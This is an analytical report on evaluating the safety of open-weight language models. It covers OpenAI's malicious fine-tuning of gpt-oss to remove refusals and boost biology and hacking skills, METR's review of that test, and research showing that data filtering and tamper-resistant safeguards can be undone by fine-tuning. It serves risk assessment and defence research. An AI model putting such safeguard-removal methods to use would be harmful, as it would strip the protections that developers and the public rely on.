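Deutscher reported that Reflection AI released Beam with tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safety guardrails. For example, a company that trains Beam on its own computer code could check whether the training had accidentally made the model more likely to help with fraud. But the tools help only people who want to keep the guardrails, and offering them is different from publishing the results of Reflection's own tests.

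Reflection AI's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* gives some evidence of how the company intended to run those tests. Reflection was seeking a safety lead to run its red-teaming, including tests for security problems, misuse and misaligned behaviour, and to confirm that every release met its risk thresholds. It is a good sign that a young company wanted someone with the authority to hold up a release, but the advertisement doesn't show what thresholds Reflection applied to Beam or how the model scored.

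Reflection also published compressed versions of Beam's weights, which store each number with less precision so that the model needs less hardware. Compression reduces quality somewhat and could also change how the model responds to harmful requests. A refusal rate measured on the standard version may be slightly wrong for the compressed version that someone with modest hardware runs. Developers that release compressed weights should report which versions they tested.

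Moonshot AI said it had cut hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai disclosed that it had held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks of further safety evaluation. A delay can put a company behind its competitors, so it is better evidence of concern than a general assurance. Neither step shows how much risk remained. To judge Moonshot's change, readers would need hacking scores from before and after it, and a test of whether modest fine-tuning restored the skills.

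Amazon's launch post for Ergo opens by comparing the abilities of thirteen models, eight of them open-weight. Amazon marks which scores came from independently run leaderboards and which came from its own tests. It also used private tasks that it had kept out of Ergo's training data. These practices would be just as valuable for safety results, because readers could see whether a developer had graded its own model and whether the model might have been trained on the test tasks.

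Amazon's earlier safety evaluations of its Nova models cannot replace tests of Ergo. Those models were closed and trained differently, and Ergo's coding and agent skills could bring it closer to Amazon's hacking threshold. The same caution applies to Meta, whose most detailed published results concern closed versions of Muse Spark. A developer can reuse its methods on a new model but has to run the tests again.

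Even complete model cards would be hard to compare. Suppose one developer reports that its model refuses 98% of harmful requests, while another reports 90%. The second model could still be the more cautious one if its developer used subtler requests, allowed several attempts at each or counted a partial answer as a failure. Comparing the models fairly requires giving both the same requests under the same conditions and grading their answers the same way.

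## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They reported the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Google and Meta had estimated the possible harm from earlier open-weight models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates do not cover altered copies of a model, so the OpenAI researchers altered the model themselves, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

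Before releasing the weights, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. It concluded that the answer to both questions was no. How much confidence those answers deserve depends on how hard the researchers tried to reach the threshold, what their tests measured and which models they chose for comparison.

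### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled group with good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed that this group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The group might therefore have enough money to train such a model and mainly lack the knowledge to do so.

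OpenAI started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and first trained it to stop refusing. In OpenAI's tests, the released model gave no unsafe answers to standard requests about violent crime and safe answers to about 98% of violence-related requests that used known jailbreaks. The version with the extra training refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

The team then trained one version of gpt-oss to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. OpenAI kept the altered models private and published only an outline of the training. It did not make a version for AI self-improvement, the third category in its framework, because gpt-oss was far below the High level there and modest fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change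 that.

For comparison, Wallace and colleagues tested three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. In the hacking tests they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

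### Results in biology

OpenAI's main evidence came from four written tests. The first consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The second is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which specialists have but rarely write down. In the third, ProtocolQA, the model has to find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, uses the same task with procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online.

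The paper shows its biology scores mainly in charts. PaperNotes' automatically written summary, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gives the scores as numbers but omits the error bars. The expert scores come from OpenAI's documents.

| Test (scores in %) | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Fully fine-tuned | Best other open model | o3 without refusals | Human experts |
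|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 63 or 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 42 or 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

Removing refusals made the largest difference, raising the score on the long questions from zero to 62.5%. The released model already contained the knowledge needed for those answers. Everything the researchers did afterwards added between two and nine percentage points on each test.

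OpenAI used two expert baselines for tacit knowledge. An expert who did better than about 80% of the others scored 63%, and the experts as a group scored 80% when their most common answer counted as the group's answer. The fine-tuned model scored between the two. On both tests of laboratory mistakes, it scored well below the experts, even though OpenAI had added training data aimed at this weakness.

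Small differences in the table mean little. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, while the PaperNotes figures put it one point below. They also warn that some of their error bars are several percentage points wide. OpenAI tested models on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions. If those are a random sample of the laboratory problems a user might face, a score of 25.7% has a margin of error of up to 12 points either way (1.96 × √(0.257 × 0.743 / 52) ≈ 0.12). Comparisons between models are more precise because all the models answered the same questions. Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss significantly better than the other open models on TroubleshootingBench, both before and after fine-tuning.

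SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. More training did not always raise scores. On SecureBio's virology questions, the version with only its refusals removed scored 42.2% and the fully trained version scored 36.4%, though with 101 questions this difference could easily be due to chance. An attacker would keep whichever version worked best for the task, so a worst-case estimate should use the highest score any version reached.

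### Results in hacking

Fine-tuning slightly raised the model's score on professional-level capture-the-flag hacking challenges, but the difference was within the error bars, and the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3. OpenAI kept these challenges out of training, gave each model 16 attempts at each one, and used the results to estimate the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues label the error bars as 95% intervals, but the method they describe uses the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would give 90% intervals. The bars also reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same challenges, so they would be wider if they accounted for the choice of challenges.

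OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes several connected steps. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed one without hints, in 30 trials per test. A model with a 3% chance of success on one network would still fail all 30 trials about 40% of the time (0.97^30 ≈ 0.40). If it had the same chance on each of the five networks, it would fail all 150 trials only about 1% of the time (0.97^150 ≈ 0.01), so failure on all five is fairly strong evidence against a 3% success rate on every network.

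The gain was small partly because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The web browser also helped little, because the model did not use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent tasks, and training it on hacking puzzles did little to fix the remaining weaknesses.

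An attacker can also just try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need by fitting this curve to their results:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how much repeated attempts resemble each other. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. A model that keeps making the same mistake has a lower α and gains less from each retry. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws may be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network they would probably alert the defenders.

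### Whether real attackers could do better

OpenAI's case for release holds only if its simulated attacker was at least as capable as real ones, its test results correspond to real harm, and it compared gpt-oss with the right models.

The premise about the attacker was reasonable for most criminals in 2025. OpenAI used the same training system as for its own reasoning models, along with biology data that took specialist knowledge to assemble, and few outsiders could match that. A government with better resources could train its own model, so it would have less need for gpt-oss.

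But the researchers did not try everything. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and patchy. For example, it covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple harnesses, although other researchers had improved results by dividing the work among several agents. They tried three more ways to raise the hacking scores, and none added more than four points. OpenAI describes its hacking scores as probable lower bounds, which is more accurate than "worst case" in the paper's title.

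An attacker might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out before training, when it roughly halved several sets of biology-related data. To test whether this mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been filtered in the same way. The two did about equally well in biology, which suggests that restoring the missing data would not help an attacker much, but also that removing it had offered little protection. The comparison is indirect, and Wallace and colleagues still list further training on the missing material as something that could raise the scores.

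The threat model also assumes the attacker works alone. In its review of the test, METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate research and then publishes the result. An attacker could start from that version without paying for the improvement. OpenAI's threat model excludes this case, even though building on one another's models is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

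OpenAI's technical lead over outsiders also shrinks with time. For example, the free PyTorch software for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open supports reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that OpenAI used in its test. Outsiders still need computing power and good data, but they no longer have to build all the software themselves.

### What the tests measure

OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps people with basic training, but it compared the model's scores with those of scientists with doctorates. The scores are indirect evidence of whether the model reaches that threshold, because a model that knows less than a virologist can still greatly help someone who knows almost nothing, and one that beats a virologist on written tests can be of little use to someone who has never handled a cell culture.

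An uplift study measures this kind of help more directly. Researchers give one group access to the model and another only ordinary resources, then compare how well each completes a harmless task that needs similar skills. Krishna and colleagues describe how Amazon's safety team used uplift studies, benchmarks and expert red-teaming to evaluate its closed model Nova 2.0 Lite. Uplift studies are slow, need many participants and can miss small effects, but they include the human users the threshold is about. OpenAI reported no uplift study of gpt-oss.

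Most of OpenAI's biology tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. This is sensible because a realistic test could itself be hazardous, and mistakes in ordinary laboratory work probably slow down would-be attackers too. SecureBio added some red-teaming by experts, who could follow up on the model's answers, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. It judged the fine-tuned gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

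OpenAI also points out that gpt-oss can process only text, which makes it less useful in a laboratory, where people often need to interpret images. This protection is limited because a user can describe what happened in words or have another model describe a photograph.

Even the hardest of the five networks in the hacking test was simpler than a large company's systems, so, as with ExploitBench, a poor result is more informative than a good one. OpenAI got a poor result, so its conclusion about hacking was better supported than its conclusion about biology.

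### The choice of comparison models

OpenAI's first release question was whether fine-tuning could make gpt-oss a High model, and it used o3, which was below High, as the comparison. Scoring below o3 is good evidence that gpt-oss is also below High only if the scores measure the right thing, and it doesn't show by how much. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold in biology, and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in that domain. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was only slightly below o3, so more thorough elicitation would not have had to add much to bring it to the High threshold.

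Answering the second question, what gpt-oss would add, requires comparing it with models that people could already download. The test was cautious in one respect, because it probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over those models. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but they mostly tested its competitors as released, and an attacker could improve those models too.

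OpenAI's comparison may also understate the difference between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and existing open models. OpenAI concluded that some existing open model came close on most of the tests, but it was not always the same model. Kimi K2 nearly matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge but scored only 15.4% on ProtocolQA, against 28.2% for gpt-oss. A person trying to complete a long project might get more from one model that is fairly good at every step than from several that are each good at one. OpenAI also left out how easy each model is to run. The released gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, whereas DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger.

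The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss also depended on timing, and would have been larger a couple of months earlier. When OpenAI began testing, the main open competitor was DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and OpenAI relied on comparisons with them when it concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. SecureBio had finished its work by then, so those comparisons rest on OpenAI's own tests.

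In August 2025, the evidence supported the limited conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what a capable attacker could already download, and that it performed poorly at hacking even after specialised training. The evidence was weaker for the claim that no attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's High capability threshold in biology.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method while it could still make changes. METR published its account in October 2025. METR's reviewers read an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts of a fine-tuned model at work. They also met OpenAI's researchers, for an hour according to OpenAI. The draft results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the full experiment on gpt-oss.

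OpenAI asked METR only for suggestions about better elicitation or additional tests that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish it. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve the text of its review. METR made one substantive cut at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says the cut did not alter its conclusions, but readers cannot learn what changed between the two versions.

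METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Corrected a version that had overstated performance, and retested all models |
| Train on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing or more attempts | Published plots for some tests |
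| State the attacker's assumed money, skill and data | Described them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from a lack of ability | Reported results for a version without refusals |
| Publish clear criteria for rating a model High, and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

These changes improved ProtocolQA, whose earlier version had been faulty. The attention to it made sense because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time, so much of the case that a model was below High depended on this one benchmark.

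OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but the table in METR's review adds up to eight. Across all reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations. It declined to use stronger harnesses in every test because it expected little benefit. It also rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, arguing that the benchmark measured something the others missed.

The most serious gap that remained was in the criteria for High. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds set before it saw the results. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. In the biology table, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the 63% expert baseline on tacit knowledge but not the 80% baseline, so whether it met the criteria on that part depends on which baseline OpenAI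 used. Readers therefore cannot check the conclusion even if they accept every score. METR suggests that developers could at least give their thresholds to outside reviewers before testing begins, which would not require publishing anything sensitive.

### How the result has aged

The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for 2026 with a slightly different summary. The 2025 version reports that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The conference version instead concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

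That conclusion about gpt-oss has held up reasonably well, mainly because attackers now have better models to choose from. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published by The Next Web, places GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on a simulated company network, while in 2025 none of the models in OpenAI's test completed even an easy one, although the results are not directly comparable because the networks differed. Developers have also worked hard, for commercial reasons, to fix the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, such as poor planning and clumsy use of tools.

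The results are therefore not evidence that the open models of 2026 are safe. Wallace and colleagues expected this. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach High, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as protections that resist fine-tuning. The scores for gpt-oss itself could also change, because better harnesses now exist and an attacker could train gpt-oss on the output of a stronger open model. However, an attacker who had the stronger model would have little reason to do this.

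OpenAI later applied the result to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models it fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. In the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, OpenAI explains that it used no additional biology or hacking data and so considered the earlier worst-case estimate still valid. Reusing an estimate this way is reasonable when a developer makes a small change to a model it has already tested, but not for a new generation of models or a version with much more training as an agent.

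No other developer seems to have published a comparable test of its own open-weight model by early December 2026, though Meta may be an exception if its model card for Muse Spark Open reports the kind of training its April framework required. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Meta also took the simpler precaution of keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, partly for security reasons.

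Outside researchers can do some of this work after a release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, presents software that compares a model's dangerous abilities before and after someone removes its safeguards. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the difference grew with model size. If the pattern continues, refusal rates will be most misleading for the largest open models. Muse Spark Open has about twice as many parameters as the largest model they tested.

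## Experiments on protections meant to survive modification

As OpenAI's test of gpt-oss showed, a model can refuse to answer questions about biological threats and still have the knowledge to answer them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, gives the common explanation that safety training often adds a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities that stay in the model, so fine-tuning only has to remove the wrapper.

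In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how easily tampering makes open-weight models answer harmful requests. They put 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters through nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to how willing, specific and convincing they were, and counted only results where the model lost at most a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test. Without that limit, one model's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method within the limit. Smaller trials on models of 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

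Researchers are working on two ways to make protections survive modification. One is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that a model still lacks the knowledge after someone removes its refusals. The other is to train the model so that its safeguards resist later fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase how much of both is needed.

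### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The main test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They trained one model on all the text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that people could misuse.

The filter searched for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from scientific papers on the subject. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two of these terms. This excluded 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training, many of them harmless. In a less strict version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the last phase and kept those it classified as safe. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

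The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of background knowledge related to biological weapons. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that doesn't show the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

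The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, but the filtered models remained ignorant of the omitted material.

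O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But their models were weak, because they stopped training once the models could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions and did not turn them into chatbots. They could have missed a side effect that appears only in stronger models. Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many parameters as these models.

The protection fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer with the right abstract from a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find this information itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model would add little, because a person with the same tool could read the document directly. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project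 in which the model has to combine many documents.

Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics, stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts. However, none of the defences, alone or combined, survived fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

Fine-tuning for ten thousand steps is also inexpensive. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. Good training data may cost an attacker more. Creating the WMDP benchmarks and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble. But once someone shared a suitable dataset, other attackers would not need to create their own.

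Filtering seems to work better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no special facts. Bengio and colleagues add that it works better on broad fields than on narrow behaviours. How a developer builds the filter also matters. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss appears to have achieved little, and Casper and colleagues say such differences in results are hard to explain because developers often don't report in their model cards how much data they removed.

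### More precise filters and active suppression

Most later experiments use medicine as a harmless stand-in, because small models are too weak to show dangerous abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a news article could lose its medical phrases and keep the rest. They compared how well models of up to 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match their largest token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The effect grew with model size.

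Rathi and Radford also tested the old worry that a filtered model can't refuse a danger it doesn't understand. After the same refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents did worse because it also refused many harmless questions. More precise filters also carry a political risk. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that the same techniques let a developer suppress any information it dislikes.

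Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and the model with both filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million. That is a twentyfold improvement, but still only 0.01% of the model's original training data, or roughly the text of twenty novels.

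### Whether ignorance slows relearning

All this work assumes that a model with no information about a subject will be slow to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that such a model can learn quickly. One of their examples is a model with a single weight, a, which outputs a·x for an input x of either 1 or −1. The correct output is x. With a = 0, the model always outputs zero, which gives no information about the correct answer. Its error is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

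Rosati and colleagues then retested the Deep Ignorance models. Before fine-tuning, they rewrote some models' weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which leaves the answers unchanged but alters how fast the model learns. These are the average scores on WMDP-Bio after 293 steps:

| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
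| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the questions used in fine-tuning, the rewritten filtered model matched the unfiltered model. On new questions it stayed six points behind, though with three runs of each model this could be chance. Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once testers account for the form of the weights. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a test of 293 steps, when O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000. An attacker could also try to speed up the unfiltered model's training, so comparing against that model in its original form may understate what filtering achieves.

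Their more modest conclusion is better supported. Filtering can still be useful, but a developer can't prove that a model will resist fine-tuning just by showing that the hazardous material was absent from its training. The developer also has to test how fast the model learns that material when fine-tuned, and let the simulated attacker use the same simple tricks that a real one could.

### Safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning

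The other remedy hardens the finished model instead of changing its training data. One well-known method, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model to make the attack less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to withstand its creators' own red-teaming.

Later tests gave less favourable results. Qi and colleagues examined claims of durability in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025). O'Brien and colleagues report that both they and another team found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. More broadly, Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps, but that outside testers have confirmed resistance to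 several hundred steps at most for defences added after pretraining.

This is partly because the inventor of a defence also chooses the attacks used to test it. Changing the optimiser's settings or the training examples can make a failed attack succeed, so Hossain and colleagues searched over many settings for each model. When they tested a published version of Llama 3 protected with TAR, its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. They also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

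The effectiveness of Booster, one of those defences, depends heavily on the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned it against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. On one model, it cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version they tried. Booster might therefore protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few harmful examples, but it would do little to stop someone who wants a harmful model.

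### Durability and the decision to release

Researchers have no standard unit for durability. They measure it in steps, tokens, compute or effort, and they also disagree about when an attack has succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of further training, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's failed after 0.10 million. The models differed in size and training, but the studies also used different tests of success. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, which it can probably do partly by picking up style and vocabulary. A test of useful answers is more informative for a release decision, provided the developer states the attacker's budget.

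Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models. Several of them bear directly on whether a model is safe to publish:

- **Which alterations to test.** Most studies of durability use fine-tuning. Users can also compress a model, merge it with another or train a new model on its answers, and researchers have not tested tamper-resistant training against deliberate attacks of these kinds. A developer that tests only fine-tuning may miss an easier route.
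- **How much resistance is enough.** Thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and nobody knows how far the difficulty of getting data would hold attackers back. A developer can therefore rank two protections without knowing whether either would stop anyone.
- **How much ignorance matters when a model can search.** Human experts find answers in their own field more easily than novices do, so a filtered model may also make poorer use of a search engine. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. A developer could run one before release.
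- **Whether filtering works at full scale.** Larger models may learn a subject from fewer examples and so need stricter filters. Mistakes may come to light only at the end of a long training run, when the remedy could be to start again.

A developer might also release a model in stages, keeping some of the layers on its own server while watching how people use the rest. Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how easily outsiders could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. Other problems they list matter mainly after release, such as tracing which models were derived from a published one and testing thousands of altered copies.

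### Whether filtering could work for hacking

Much of the relevant knowledge in biology and medicine is in specialised documents, but hacking is harder to separate from useful work. Someone looking for a flaw to exploit reads code, guesses where it might break and tests the guess, much as a programmer does when fixing a bug. Casper and colleagues treat the overlap between attack and defence in cybersecurity as an open question for filtering.

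Some of the knowledge does seem separable. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to a model for each sensitive field and directed much of what the model learned from that field's texts into the module, which they could then delete. They tried this with papers on virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity, and with code in Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised code. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, and both worked better as the models grew. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that removed biology learned from Wikipedia, though it required some extra computing power.

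This could ease the conflict between helping defenders and withholding capabilities from attackers. A developer could train one model, give vetted security teams the complete version and publish the weights without the cybersecurity module.

But Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. A model that is worse at predicting security papers may still be good at finding flaws in a program, especially since mainstream code stayed in the training data. They also limited their simulated attacker to about half a million tokens. They warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a harmful skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

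Incomplete labelling is another difficulty. When the researchers labelled only half the data, the filtered model predicted the sensitive texts as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%, probably because each module also learned from unlabelled text that resembled its subject. Security knowledge is scattered across bug reports, forums and code comments, so a real filter would probably miss much of it.

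Filtering would help least against the kind of attacker that ExploitBench simulates, who starts from a published security fix and can put it in the prompt. Fixing the general agentic weaknesses that held gpt-oss back can also make a model a better hacker, even if it has never read a security paper. Filtering may stop a model from learning particular techniques, but there is little evidence that it could keep a strong coding model below a developer's hacking threshold.

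## Government tests of open models

CAISI and UK AISI have published tests of open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones, and nearly all the tests are about hacking. For some models, these are the only hacking results available. Z.ai reported coding scores when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but nothing on hacking, refusals or resistance to hijacking, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

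| Model | Results published | Hacking tests | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | CVE-Bench; Cybench | 36.7%; 40.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | CVE-Bench; Cybench | 50.5%; 40.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | ExploitBench; CTF-Archive Diamond; The Last Ones | 21.4%; 39.3%; step 11 of 32 on average |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ExploitBench; The Last Ones | 32.2%; step 17 of 32 on average, one full completion in ten attempts |
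| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Doing Life; Doing Life Advanced; Zero Energy | 3 completions in 10 attempts; 1 in 10; 0 in 12 |

Scores in different rows cannot be compared directly, because the institutes moved to harder tests as models improved. For example, Anthropic's closed model Opus 4 scored 66.7% on CVE-Bench, while its much newer Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench.

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

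CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot AI released it, and compared it with three DeepSeek models it had tested earlier. The evaluation used CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks real software with known flaws, and Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag puzzles. CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The best open-weight model for hacking at the end of 2025 depended on the test. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 42.2% on CVE-Bench, below K2 Thinking, and 49.5% on Cybench, above it.

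CAISI also measured things that have little to do with catastrophic risk. It found that K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when prompted in Chinese and 7% in English. In its first month, K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had in its own first month. Download counts help estimate how many ordinary users a model's flaws will reach, but they are of little use for estimating misuse, since a capable attacker needs only one copy.

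Neither institute seems to have published a comparable report on the American open models Muse Spark Open, Beam or Ergo by early December 2026.

### What the hacking tests measure

The institutes use short tasks to test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI compares models over time on 70 of them: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. A model gets five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at all four levels. AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with twenty times as many tokens and found that the same closed models were the nearest matches. The lower token limit therefore probably didn't distort the ranking, although eight expert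 tasks are too few to distinguish closely matched models at that level.

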